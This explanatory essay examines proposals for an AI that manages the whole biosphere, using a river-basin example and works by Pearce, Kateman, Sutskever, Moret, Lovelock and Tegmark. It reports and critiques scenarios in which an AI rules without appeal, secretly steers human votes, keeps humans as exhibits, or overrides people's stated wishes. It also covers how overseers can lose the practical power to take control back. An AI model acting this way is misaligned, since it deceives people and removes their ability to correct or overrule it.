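# Human freedom and status in a biosphere managed by AI

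## What would it mean for an AI to manage all life on Earth?

The biosphere is all living things on Earth, together with the land, water and air they live in. It includes the bacteria in the soil of a wheat field, the wheat and the farmer. People already alter the biosphere on a vast scale, mostly without a plan. Some writers propose that an advanced artificial intelligence should one day take over its care, and others expect or fear that one will. The hardest questions arise if the AI would look after every kind of life and treat humans as one population among many.

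Here, a managing AI is one with the power to make and carry out decisions about the living world, including decisions that bind people. Software that can close a fishery, so that boats must stay in port, is a managing AI, while software that only counts whales is not.

The favorable term for this role is stewardship, which means looking after something for its own good or on another's behalf rather than for the steward's profit. A guardian who invests an orphan's inheritance is a steward, but a timber company that replants a hillside to fell it again in forty years is not, even if the hillside is green until then.

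Whom a steward should look after depends on moral status, the property of mattering morally in one's own right. A dog is usually thought to have moral status, so kicking it wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking a parked car wrongs the car's owner. Many philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A person who burns a hand feels pain, but a thermostat responds to heat without, as far as anybody can tell, feeling anything. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees, and about whether a species or a forest can have it.

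Two more terms describe the freedom of people under management. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to run their own life for their own reasons, as when a farmer sells the herd at fifty to train as a nurse. Self-government is a people's collective control over its laws and future, as when a town votes to tax itself for a new sewer. People can have either without the other. A colonial governor may let inhabitants marry, trade and worship as they like but give them no say in the laws. A self-governing town may vote to ban the activity a resident cares about most.

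### Who has the last word

Imagine a river basin with farms, a town and a native fish that has declined to a few hundred adults. In a dry August, the river carries 100 units of water a day. The farms take 60 for crops and cattle, the town takes 15, and 25 stay in the river. The fish needs 40 to spawn, so the farms, the town or both would have to give up 15 units.

Suppose the AI only advises. It forecasts the flow, estimates that the fish will fail to spawn for the third year running, and recommends that the farms give up 15 units until October. The farmers object at a hearing, and the elected basin council settles on a cut of 8 units, which the town pays for. This may be a poor decision, since it leaves the fish 7 units short, but the council made it, and voters who dislike it can replace the council. An AI that only advises can also end up ruling without anyone choosing that it should.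 A council that has approved two hundred recommendations in a row, and employs no water engineer of its own, would find it hard to refuse the next one.

Now suppose the council gives the AI control of the sluice gates under a mandate that the council can revoke. The terms are that the town's share never falls below 12 units, that farmers who lose water receive payment, that a tribunal hears complaints, and that a majority of the council can suspend the arrangement at any time. One night the AI cuts the farms' water by 15 units without a vote. A farmer who finds her gate shut at dawn can go to the tribunal or wait for the next council election. The townspeople still control the terms, but not individual decisions. The value of that control depends on whether they could actually take back the gates. If the last people who knew how to run them retired years ago, the council has the legal power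 to revoke the mandate but no practical way to use it.

An AI that governs without appeal sets the river's flow, and no council, court or vote can overturn its decision. It might consult the residents, and it might run the river better than the council did. But water determines what a valley can grow and how many people can live there, so the AI's decisions would soon also determine which fields stay in use and whether the town may build more houses. A resident who objects can only ask the AI to reconsider. Political philosophers call it domination to be subject to such a power, even if the ruler never abuses it.

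These arrangements may all involve the same 15 units and benefit the fish equally, but they differ in whether the people who bear the cut could have stopped it.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Under consented guidance, people authorise an AI to help them act in line with their own higher goals. Under technocratic imposition, somebody else defines or enforces the goals for them. The distinction suits a personal assistant very well, but it suits an AI managing a river less well because a river has only one flow at a time. A farmer who wants to keep the old water allocation and a neighbour who wants the fish back cannot each pick an AI that agrees with them. Consent has to be collective, and some people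 will live under terms they voted against. The paper does make room for communities as well as individual users, and it favours many legitimate centres of oversight over a single one. A river basin council is about the right size for such a centre, but the atmosphere and the oceans are harder to oversee this way because no community has one to itself.

### What the AI would protect

The townspeople would also want to know what the AI is for. It might protect human interests, the welfare of all sentient individuals, or the health of species and ecosystems. These goals are often compatible. Clean water, for example, serves all three. But they conflict over the basin's cattle and carp. The farms keep 10,000 cattle, many of them in crowded yards. The basin also has about 30,000 introduced carp, which are part of the native fish's trouble because they eat its eggs, but which the town's anglers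 enjoy catching.

An AI that protects human interests would work out what the native fish is worth to people. It could be worth a lot, because it attracts visitors, provides food, pleases people who like knowing it is there, and serves as a warning sign for the town's drinking water. If that value were less than the value of the lost harvest, the AI would leave the farms their 60 units and perhaps keep a few fish in a hatchery. It would leave the carp in place because the anglers like them.

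Some writers favour sentient alignment, which means building AI to act in the interests of all sentient beings, not just humans. Such an AI might begin with the cattle yards, where much of the basin's avoidable suffering probably occurs. If both native fish and carp can feel pain, it would have no special reason to prefer the natives, and poisoning 30,000 carp to save a few hundred natives would seem to do far more harm than good. Even the extra water is not obviously a benefit, because it could lead to more spawning. In a stable population, fish that lay thousands of eggs leave only about enough survivors to replace themselves, so most of the young die. If those young can suffer, more spawning may mean more suffering.

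Holists believe that species and ecosystems have value in themselves, beyond the value of their individual members. An AI built on holism would treat the native species as irreplaceable and the carp in this river as a threat to it. It would take the 15 units from the farms and poison the carp. It might also reduce the herd to protect the riverbanks, without considering how the cattle fare in the yards.

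Each of these AIs is benevolent by its own standard, yet a resident could reasonably dread any of them. A builder could mix the aims, as Laukkonen and colleagues do when they call for AI that supports "human and ecological flourishing". But someone or something must still weigh the aims against each other, and in August that means deciding how many tonnes of harvest a spawning season is worth.

An AI's aims are also independent of its authority. An AI whose decisions can't be appealed could care only about people, while one that cares deeply about the fish could be an adviser whom the council ignores. People can therefore object to an AI's power without objecting to concern for animals or rivers, and a good argument for protecting the fish doesn't give the AI the right to control the gates.

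### The human share of the living world

By nearly every measure, humans now use a disproportionate share of the planet, so "one population among many" is an odd description of them. The phrase is more accurate by headcount, since *Homo sapiens* is a single species and small animals vastly outnumber large ones.

About 8.3 billion people were alive in mid-2026, according to the projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which relies on United Nations data. The United Nations, in *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), expected the number to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so an AI that took charge in the coming decades would be managing a growing human population.

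Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the total weight of all their living members. Researchers estimate human biomass at about 398 million tonnes by multiplying the 2021 population of 7.95 billion by an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included. Humans make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals, from deer to whales, 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Cattle alone make up 38%, more than humans. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

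The estimate for wild mammals is the least certain of these. Researchers had global counts for only about 6% of land species and modelled the rest. But those few species make up most of the weight, and Our World in Data finds that no reasonable change of assumptions would bring the wild share close to 10%. The figures for birds are much less certain than those for mammals. Poultry make up about 71% of bird biomass on the central estimate, but the two methods used to estimate the wild total give 5 million and 24 million tonnes, so the share of wild birds could be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

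This situation is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and their animals have since reached about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. Caltech's *Human dominance soars while wild biomass and movement decline* puts the current wild total at 60 million tonnes. Much of this decline does not show up in extinction counts. Greenspoon and colleagues found that marine mammals lost about 70% of their biomass over the period, although only about 2% of their species are recorded as extinct.

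Farming takes up 44% of the world's habitable land, which excludes ice, desert and other barren ground, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). That is 48 million square kilometres, about five times the area of the United States. A thousand years ago, farming took up perhaps 4 million. Grazing and animal feed account for 80% of today's farmland, yet meat, dairy and farmed fish supply only 17% of the world's calories and 38% of its protein. The main uncertainty is in dry rangelands, where it is hard to tell how much land herds use.

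Scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research also track nine planetary boundaries. Each is a limit on human pressure on a process that keeps the Earth stable, beyond which the risk of severe and lasting damage rises. The institute's annual Planetary Health Check for 2026 finds that humanity has crossed seven. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus, and "novel entities", which are synthetic substances such as plastics. Land use, freshwater and ocean acidification are at increasing risk. *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026) reports that pressure on all seven is at its highest recorded level, while the other two, the ozone layer and airborne particles, have improved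 over the past decade.

An AI doesn't have to care about nature for its own sake to take these boundaries seriously, because they are partly meant to keep the planet safe for people. The boundaries don't settle who should be in charge, but they do show that humans are more like the careless managers of a reserve than like one of the populations in it. Calling humans one population among many therefore means proposing a change in their position, or making a moral claim about how much they should count. It also follows that managing the biosphere would mostly mean managing people. In the river basin, farms take 60 of the 100 units, so an AI that could not give orders to farmers could do very little for the fish.

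### What AI does in conservation today

No current use of AI in conservation comes close to managing all life on Earth. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), which was partly funded by Google DeepMind, reviews more than 8,500 publications on AI in the sustainability sciences. It sorts the uses of AI into collecting data, predicting and assisting decisions. The review focuses on AI as a research tool, so it doesn't cover every system in the field, but the division of labour between AI and people is much the same across its examples.

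Much of the work is recognizing species. AI systems sort millions of underwater images by species, identify small whales by their calls, and help find rare animals from traces of DNA in seawater. Other systems make forecasts. For example, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration uses machine learning to predict harmful algal blooms in the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Erie from water temperature, nutrients, salinity, wind and satellite readings. Health officials and fishery managers act on these forecasts.

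AI comes closest to a management role at sea. Neural networks can search satellite images for "dark vessels", fishing boats that have switched off their tracking signals, and estimate how much fishing goes unreported. Planners in Emilia-Romagna, Italy, have tested AI-supported software that compares ways of dividing the sea among its users. In these cases AI only advises, as at the advisory level in the river basin example, and people still decide. An official chooses whether to send a patrol boat, and a government draws the boundary of a protected area.

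Galaz and colleagues also give reasons for caution about going further. They cite a UNESCO estimate that more than 90% of marine ecosystems lack the data needed to manage them effectively. A model that works on a large, well-measured farm may give bad results on a small one, and a model trained on past conditions may fail once an ecosystem shifts. Users add errors when they read more into a result than the system can support. The report does describe an AI that learned to control equipment directly, but this Google DeepMind system works indoors, adjusting the fans and chillers in the company's data centres to save energy.

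## Who has proposed it, and what would the AI do?

Most of the people who have described an AI in charge of the living world work outside conservation. They include a utilitarian philosopher, an animal advocate, the founder of an AI company and the chemist who argued that life keeps the Earth's climate fit for life. Some recommend the arrangement and others only expect it, and they differ widely on how much people would still decide.

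### Managing wild animals by computer

The British philosopher David Pearce set out the most detailed programme in *Reprogramming Predators* (BLTC, 2009). He is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by the happiness and suffering they cause, whoever feels it. He wants to end involuntary suffering in every creature capable of it. In his view, a zebra matters as much as a human toddler if the two can suffer equally, so people who would stop a lion from killing the toddler should also stop it from killing the zebra.

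The programme begins on farms, with laboratory-grown meat cheap and tasty enough to replace slaughter. It then moves to the wild, where Pearce considers two ways to deal with predators. Managers could give lions contraceptives and let them die out, while computers regulate the fertility of zebra and buffalo so that the herds don't outgrow the parks. Or they could keep lions, feed them laboratory-grown meat, and alter them, either by changing their genes or by fitting them with electrodes, cameras and GPS trackers so that a computer could reward peaceful behaviour with pleasure. Pearce cites rats that researchers already steer with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, and a Kenyan lioness that adopted baby oryx at least six times between 2002 and 2004.

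*Reprogramming The Biosphere* (Pearce, 2020) adds a newer genetic tool to the plan, the gene drive. Gene drives are engineered genetic elements that pass to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring and so spread through a wild population. A drive could shrink a population of fast-breeding animals by skewing its sex ratio. It could also spread mild versions of SCN9A, a gene that affects how strongly an animal feels pain. With these tools, the nearer goal becomes a "low pain" biosphere rather than a painless one. Pearce expects computing power to make it possible to surveil and manage every cubic metre of the planet. He thinks a hundred-year plan is technically feasible, though a thousand-year plan may be more realistic socially.

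In this programme AI is one tool among several, and people set the aims. Pearce calls for coordinated action by national governments and the United Nations. This resembles the river basin whose council lets the AI operate its sluice gates and can take back control. After a century, though, taking back control might be very hard. If lions no longer hunted and a computer kept every herd at its proper size, switching off the system could lead to mass starvation.

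Pearce's scheme partly covers humans. Its fertility controls range from family planning for humans to contraceptives for elephants and gene drives for small animals, although he mentions no compulsion for people. He also predicts that "archaic" humans will disappear, because people will rewrite their own genes until their descendants are something else. He adds that predicting this is not the same as advocating it.

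The New Atlantis, an American journal, carried the objection that reprogramming an essential feature of something as complex as the biosphere amounts to destroying it, just as burning a leaf does more than change its oxygen content. Pearce would use computer modelling and trials in sealed miniature biospheres, and he regards today's uncontrolled habitat destruction as the greater ecological danger. When io9, a science and science-fiction site, asked him about the role of predators in keeping ecosystems in balance, he replied that malarial mosquitoes keep human populations in check too, meaning that a useful function does not justify a cruel way of performing it.

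That is a fair reply about lions, since contraception could in principle have the same effect, but it is less convincing about other animals. Pearce puts Africa's lions at about 30,000, few enough to track one by one, but he puts the Earth's insects at 10 quintillion and hopes that a truly utopian world would spare even them from hunger. Researchers could learn little about a food web on that scale from a sealed dome with a few species. The comparison with habitat destruction does not settle much either, because people could stop destroying habitats without taking over the animals' lives. Pearce lists restoring the wild and conserving what is left as alternatives, but rejects them because he thinks they ignore how individual animals feel.

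### An AI that cares about every sentient being

Pearce trusts human governments to set the aims. Brian Kateman, co-founder of a foundation that campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, is more worried about what humans want. Most AI safety work tries to make AI pursue the aims its builders or users have in mind. In *The real AI nightmare*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 2024, Kateman fears that this work will succeed. An AI that did exactly what people wanted might run factory farms on a larger scale, with fewer workers present who could object to something horrifying. He notes that Tyson Foods, CP Foods and Mowi were already experimenting with AI systems for tasks such as feeding animals, monitoring their growth, and controlling them with sounds or electric shocks.

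Kateman's alternative is what he calls sentient alignment, which would also cover any AI systems that turn out to be sentient. He suggests that an AI that considered the fate of all sentient beings might close zoos, ban animal testing, or destroy "nonessential ecosystems" to reduce the suffering of wild animals. He accepts that this could often conflict with what people want. He quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, author of *Animal Liberation*, who thinks a benevolent superintelligence would produce a better world "even if we don't control it", although the interests of animals or AIs might sometimes outweigh human ones.

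The examples require far more power than the definition does. A planning tool can consider a badger's fate by warning engineers that their road will cut through its sett. Banning animal testing is a legislature's job, and destroying an ecosystem is hard to undo. Kateman does not explain who would give an AI such powers, or who would decide which ecosystems are nonessential. He objects to a handful of people at one company, with their own blind spots, defining what counts as bad, but the same objection would apply to whoever defined a nonessential ecosystem.

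Ilya Sutskever, who is trying to build the technology, supports a similar idea. He co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist, and then founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies should aspire to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". His main reason was that he thinks there is a case that such an AI would be easier to build than one that cares about humans alone.

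He assumes that the AI will itself be sentient. He argues that an efficient mind models other minds with the same circuits it uses to model itself, as human brains seem to do, and he believes that empathy emerges from this reuse. This would explain why people feel something for a wounded dog, although evolution had little reason to make them care about dogs. An AI that understood others in this way might come to care about sentient beings in general, and its builders would have to work against that tendency to confine its concern to one species.

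Each step is open to doubt. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will be sentient. An AI could also understand a mind without wishing it well, as a poker player reads an opponent's fear in order to take his money. Human sympathy for animals is real, but Sutskever allows that it may not be strong enough, and it has coexisted with factory farming for decades. If care depends on likeness to oneself, his argument also implies that an AI should care more about other AIs than about humans.

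Patel also said that there may eventually be trillions or quadrillions of AIs, so humans would be a tiny minority of the sentient beings the system cared about. If the purpose is to keep some human control over the future, he said, care for sentient life may be the wrong criterion. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best one, but said that the idea still had merit and that it would help to have a short list of ideas for companies to use when they reach that point. He added that capping the power of the strongest systems would help greatly, though he was not sure how to do it.

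With this answer, Sutskever largely concedes the objection. A cap would limit what an AI could do to people, but it would not settle how much people counted. He also warned that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system pursued something as sensible as care for sentient life "in a very single-minded way". He suggested that companies should perhaps avoid building an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Humans are less relentless, because they tire of one reward and turn to another, and governments have branches that obstruct each other.

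Sutskever did not discuss forests or fisheries, so it is unclear what his AI might do to an ecosystem. For people, he thought things could go well for quite some time if the first few very powerful systems cared for sentient life, and he mentioned a "universal high income". He was more worried about the long run, when each person might have an AI that earned money and lobbied politicians on their behalf, then sent a short report. The person would approve the report and take no further part. Sutskever's solution, which he said he disliked, was for people to become part AI through "Neuralink++", an imagined successor to Neuralink's brain implants, so that they would understand whatever the AI understood.

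### Acting on what animals would want

An AI that cares about squirrels still has to know what is good for them. The philosopher Adrià Moret proposes a way to find out in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He adapts coherent extrapolated volition, an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of AI, published in 2004.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid having programmers write today's values into a superintelligence, because they would also write in today's mistakes, perhaps permanently. A medieval programmer might have locked in serfdom. He proposed that the AI instead work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would build a detailed model of each person's mind, then give the models, not the people, more knowledge, more time to think and fewer biases. It would act on the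 wishes that the improved models had in common.

Suppose an angler in the river basin wants the AI to leave the carp alone. The AI would add to its model of her how many of the native fish's eggs the carp eat, then simulate the equivalent of years of discussion about the river between her and the farmers and biologists, using models of them too. The simulation may show that she would end up wanting the carp gone. The AI would then count that wish instead of the one she expressed at the public hearing.

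Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of humans now alive. Moret would include all sentient beings, present and future, including farm animals, wild animals and any sentient digital minds. He would count any entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because risking harm to it is worse than not risking it. Future beings' wishes would count once those beings exist. Moret rejects a simpler rule, under which the AI would satisfy everyone likely to exist after it acts, because the AI could meet it by creating vast numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes, granting those wishes, and neglecting everyone else. Under his own rule, the AI would choose which new minds to create according to the extrapolated wishes of those who already exist, and those wishes would take into account that the new minds will also have a say.

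Moret defends asking what a squirrel would want on reflection, though the question sounds absurd because squirrels do not reflect. He argues that every sentient being at least desires good experiences and freedom from bad ones, which gives the AI somewhere to start. He adds that humans cannot work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that in both cases the improvements to the model supply the missing ability. If the method can work on a human mind, it should be possible on a simpler one. He admits that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want, and that its preferences might be weird.

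Yudkowsky's formula includes the kind of person each of us wishes to be, so a human's own ideals help to guide the changes to the model. A squirrel, as far as anyone knows, has no view about what kind of squirrel it would like to become, so somebody else has to choose which abilities to add and how its simple desires should develop. This is a deeper problem than weirdness, because different choices could produce different wishes, and the result might reflect the designer more than the squirrel. The method is more reliable for wishes that hardly depend on those choices, such as the wish not to be in agony, and most of Moret's case for including animals rests on such wishes.

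His critics think the extension is unnecessary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that human preferences already include the welfare of animals, and that an AI acting on them would be less short-sighted than people are. Yudkowsky has argued that if animals do deserve consideration, better-informed humans would want to give it to them. Moret answers by imagining an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. The executive might, after enough reflection, want to treat everybody fairly, but few people would stake their future on that if their own wishes could be included directly. Moret argues that animals have even more to fear, because humans care less about other species than about other humans, and he points to factory farming as evidence. The possible harm is also enormous, because a civilization that neglected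 digital minds could easily copy suffering ones, or spread wild animals in misery to other planets.

Some objections concern fairness to people. Russell doubts that humans should build a machine that cares about animals more than humans do. Yudkowsky thinks programmers would be acting like "jerks" if they built in the preferences of people who care about animals over those of people who don't. Moret replies that Yudkowsky would include the preferences of small children and people who have never heard of AI, although they have no power over the decision, and that animals are in the same position. He also appeals to the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision should have their interests represented. Someone who thinks democracy is only for humans would not accept that this principle covers animals. But Moret is right that extrapolating only human preferences isn't neutral,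 because it is also a decision about who counts.

Another worry is that predators might contribute violent wishes. Moret expects that their victims' wishes to avoid suffering would outweigh these. That eases the worry about predators, but human wishes could be outweighed in the same way.

Moret claims that there are strong reasons to try to build this AI, but that the dangers might override them. An AI that narrowly missed the intended design might be worse than one with a less ambitious design. If it valued digital minds but misread their suffering, it could create huge numbers of them in torment. An error that reversed its goal would make it work against every sentient being. An attempt to include animals could also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

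Under this plan, the AI would still take people's wishes into account, but people would no longer have the final say on what those wishes are. If the angler protested that the AI had misunderstood her, it could reply that a wiser version of her disagreed.

### Keeping people as people keep plants

An AI steward could evolve without anyone choosing it. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from his 2019 book *Novacene*, James Lovelock predicted that today's AI would give rise to electronic beings that design and build themselves. He called them cyborgs, though they would contain no flesh. He expected them to think roughly 10,000 times faster than humans and soon surpass them in intelligence.

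Lovelock was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. It holds that living things, together with the air, oceans and rocks, form a system that keeps the planet habitable. In 1983 he and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson illustrated the idea with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with only black and white daisies. Black daisies absorb heat and do well when the planet is cold. As its sun grows brighter, white daisies, which reflect heat, spread and cool the planet, so the temperature stays fairly steady without any intention behind it.

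Lovelock's hope for humans rested on this system. He thought electronic beings would be as vulnerable to overheating as people are. Because the sun is slowly getting brighter, they would need organic life to keep the Earth cool and would have no reason to wage war on organic life. "Gaia will keep the peace," he wrote. Penguin Random House goes further in its description of *Novacene*, calling humans partners in the project.

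But the cyborgs could need organic life without needing humans. When BBC Science Focus asked Lovelock in *James Lovelock* why the cyborgs would need people, he pointed out that plants capture the sun's energy and make food, and said that the human contribution was "more on the intelligence level". Beings far more intelligent than humans could make that contribution themselves. He also acknowledged that they could cool the Earth with mirrors or other large engineering projects, in which case they might need far less organic life than he supposed. He qualified his prediction, writing that they would need us "initially at least".

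Meehan Crist makes the same objection in *Our Cyborg Progeny*, published in the London Review of Books, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep humans out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. She also notes that humans now do more than any other organism to push the planet away from conditions that suit life. A ruler that wanted a cool Earth would therefore have a reason to restrict people, whether or not it had a reason to keep them. Bryan Appleyard, who edited *Novacene*, weakens the case further in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*. He writes that the cyborgs would preserve biological life "including us", but also that Gaia would carry on without humans.

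The Gaia hypothesis behind this proposal is also disputed. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called Gaia "a metaphor, not a mechanism". Watson, who helped to create Daisyworld, came to doubt that a planet with life must regulate its climate. He suggested that complex life may exist here only because the Earth happened to stay habitable for so long. If so, the cyborgs could not rely on natural processes to regulate the climate and would have more reason to engineer it.

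The remaining reason for cyborgs to keep humans is affection. Lovelock compared the cyborgs' view of humans to the human view of plants, which are slow but well liked. He suggested that cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants, or that humans might live as well-loved pets do. He hoped for a "peaceful retirement" for humans and the rest of organic life. But people weed, prune and clear plants as well as love them, and a botanical garden needs only a few specimens of each species. None of this would give more than eight billion people any assurance that they could all stay.

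### How much freedom would remain

The physicist Max Tegmark included a zookeeper scenario among the twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*. Ariel Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarizes all twelve for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The scenarios are meant for discussion and don't predict which future is likely. Three of them provide a useful scale for judging the proposals above, although they describe rule over people and have little to do with other species.

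In the "protector god" scenario, the AI maximizes human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. The "benevolent dictator" governs openly and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

In the river basin, the protector god might arrange which witness the council heard and when, so that its members voted to cut the farms' water and believed it was their own idea. The dictator would shut the gates and publish the reason. The zookeeper might remove the farms and keep a few families beside the river.

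Daily life becomes less free from the first case to the last, but people are equally unable to challenge the AI in all of them. The protector god leaves people worse off than the dictator in one respect, because people who believe that they govern themselves have nobody to oppose. Under the dictator, the farmer whose gate closes at dawn knows who closed it and can try to organize her neighbours. Philosophers who debate a handover, the deliberate transfer of final control to a benevolent AI, disagree about how much losing the ability to challenge the AI matters if life is otherwise good.

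Lovelock's future is close to the zookeeper scenario, except that he hoped the humans would be content. An AI that followed Moret's method could resemble the dictator or the protector god, depending on how openly it acted. Pearce's proposal comes closest to leaving people in charge, provided they could still switch the system off.

| Proposal or scenario | Type | Whose interests count | What the AI may do | What is left for humans |
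|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce's managed wildlife | Recommendation | All sentient beings, by degree of sentience | Help governments monitor animals, control fertility and alter predators | Control over the aims; freedom to redesign themselves |
| Kateman's sentient alignment | Recommendation | All sentient beings, including any sentient AI | Possibly close zoos, ban animal testing and destroy some ecosystems | Consideration, which other beings' interests may outweigh |
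| Sutskever's AI that cares for sentient life | Tentative recommendation, with a warning | All sentient beings | Unspecified, ideally with a cap on its power | A high income at first; later, perhaps, merging with AI |
| Moret's extrapolated wishes | Conditional recommendation | Every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience | Whatever the improved models agree on | A share in the extrapolation, but no final word |
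| Lovelock's Novacene | Prediction | Mainly the electronic beings | Cool the planet and preserve organic life | Retirement, or life as exhibits or pets |
| Tegmark's protector god | Scenario for debate | Humans | Steer events in secret | A feeling of control |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | Scenario for debate | Mainly humans | Run society and enforce strict rules | A life under rules that most people welcome |
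| Tegmark's zookeeper | Warning | Unspecified | Anything | Captivity, for those it keeps |

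## Why give the task to an AI, and could it do the task?

Most of these writers say more about what a managing AI should care about than about why people should hand it the work. The case for doing so can be put together from their arguments:

1. Humans have managed the biosphere badly.
2. When human interests conflict with those of other species, humans settle the dispute, so they judge in their own cause.
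3. Farmed and wild animals suffer harm on a vast scale.
4. States fail to coordinate, even on goals they have agreed to.
5. A capable and impartial manager would do better.

People should therefore give the task to such a manager, and to an AI if only an AI could fill the role.

The claim that states fail to coordinate is empirical and can be checked against the record. The claim that a capable manager would do better is also mostly empirical, but it is a prediction about something nobody has built. The other claims mix fact and value. Researchers can count the cattle in a crowded yard, but whether the animals' distress matters as much as the farmer's income is a moral question. The rule against judging one's own cause comes from the courts, and it applies here only if animals have claims that a judge ought to hear. Even whether something is managed "badly" depends on the standard used, since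 a valley that lost its wolves and doubled its wheat has done well if the measure is food production and poorly if it is wildlife.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated moral premise, that whoever would manage best should be in charge. People seldom accept this in ordinary life. For example, a neighbour has no right to take a couple's children just because the neighbour would raise them better. Courts do remove children from parents who seriously harm them, and a defender of AI stewardship could compare humanity to those parents. But the parents can appeal the decision, and the court is accountable to others.

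### How strong is the charge against humans?

The collapse of wild mammals and the crossing of seven planetary boundaries are strong evidence of bad management. Extinction counts make the damage look smaller. According to Oregon State University's *Human-Altered Systems*, 338 of more than 66,000 known vertebrate species definitely died out between 1500 and 2000, or about half of one percent. That count leaves out species that nobody has seen for a long time and are probably extinct.

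The record on coordination is poor as well. For the decade to 2020, 196 nations agreed on 20 biodiversity targets and fully met none of them (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022, *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*). The same nations have since promised to have 30% of degraded ecosystems under restoration by 2030. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the wider agreement is underfunded by more than $600 billion a year. The Global Environment Facility, one of the main public funds, provides about $1.3 billion.

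Governments know about this shortfall, so a cleverer adviser would not close it. An AI could help states trust one another, for instance by checking satellite images to see whether each was keeping its promises. To raise the money itself, it would need the power to tax, or power over those who do. The failure to coordinate is therefore an argument for a stronger authority, which might be an AI or a treaty body with real penalties. States have sometimes coordinated without either. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying it, although that problem was easier because the chemicals had few producers and affordable substitutes.

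Humans tend to overlook other species when they write the rules. María Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites analyses finding that only 16–26% of ethics guidelines for AI explicitly address non-human life or the environment. But an AI would not automatically be a neutral judge. Its human builders might pass on the same habits. It would also use electricity, land and water. If its data centre drew 5 units of cooling water from the river basin in August, the AI would have its own stake in how the river's water was shared out.

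The argument for managing nature permanently rests mainly on wild animals, because they suffer in ways that people do not cause and that human restraint could not end. People also kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, many after short lives in crowded sheds. This harm supports management less directly, because people cause it and a legislature could forbid the sheds without putting anyone in charge of the biosphere.

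### Suffering in the wild

In *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, the philosopher Oscar Horta (2010) argues against the common belief that wild animals live fairly easy and happy lives. Because of this belief, many people think that caring about wild animals means leaving them alone. Horta starts from r-selection, the most widespread way of reproducing in nature, in which parents have very many offspring and invest little in each.

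As with the river basin's fish, most of the young die if the population is stable. A frog that lays 2,000 eggs in her lifetime leaves, on average, only two offspring that survive to breed. Animal Ethics' *Why wild animal suffering matters* lists starvation, dehydration, cold and being eaten alive among the ways such animals die. Horta concludes that suffering in nature vastly outweighs happiness, and that anyone who cares about animals should want to intervene. Horta (2015) quotes an 1856 letter in which Charles Darwin wrote of the "clumsy, wasteful, blundering, low, and horribly cruel works of nature".

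Nobody disputes the deaths, but it is harder to show how much suffering they involve. If each of the two surviving frogs enjoys 1,000 good days, there are 2,000 good days and 1,998 deaths, which roughly balance if an average death is as bad as one good day is good. If a death is ten times as bad as that, suffering outweighs happiness by about ten to one. If most of the young die as eggs, before they can feel anything, there may be more happiness than suffering. Nobody has measured these quantities, and nobody knows how much a tadpole feels, let alone an insect. Horta may be right about the balance, but we can't tell from population figures alone.

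The case for helping wild animals does not depend on whether their lives are good on the whole. A starving fawn's hunger is a reason to feed it either way. But the best kind of help does depend on this. The kindest policy may be to have fewer wild animals if most of their lives are bad, and to cure their diseases if most are good. An AI that wrongly judged most wild lives to be bad could remove all the animals from a forest in an attempt to be kind.

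People already help wild animals on a small scale. *Wild animal suffering*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites rescues and vaccinations as precedents. In a later book chapter, Horta argues that research could enable people to do much more, and that they should help even where this conflicts with environmentalists' aims.

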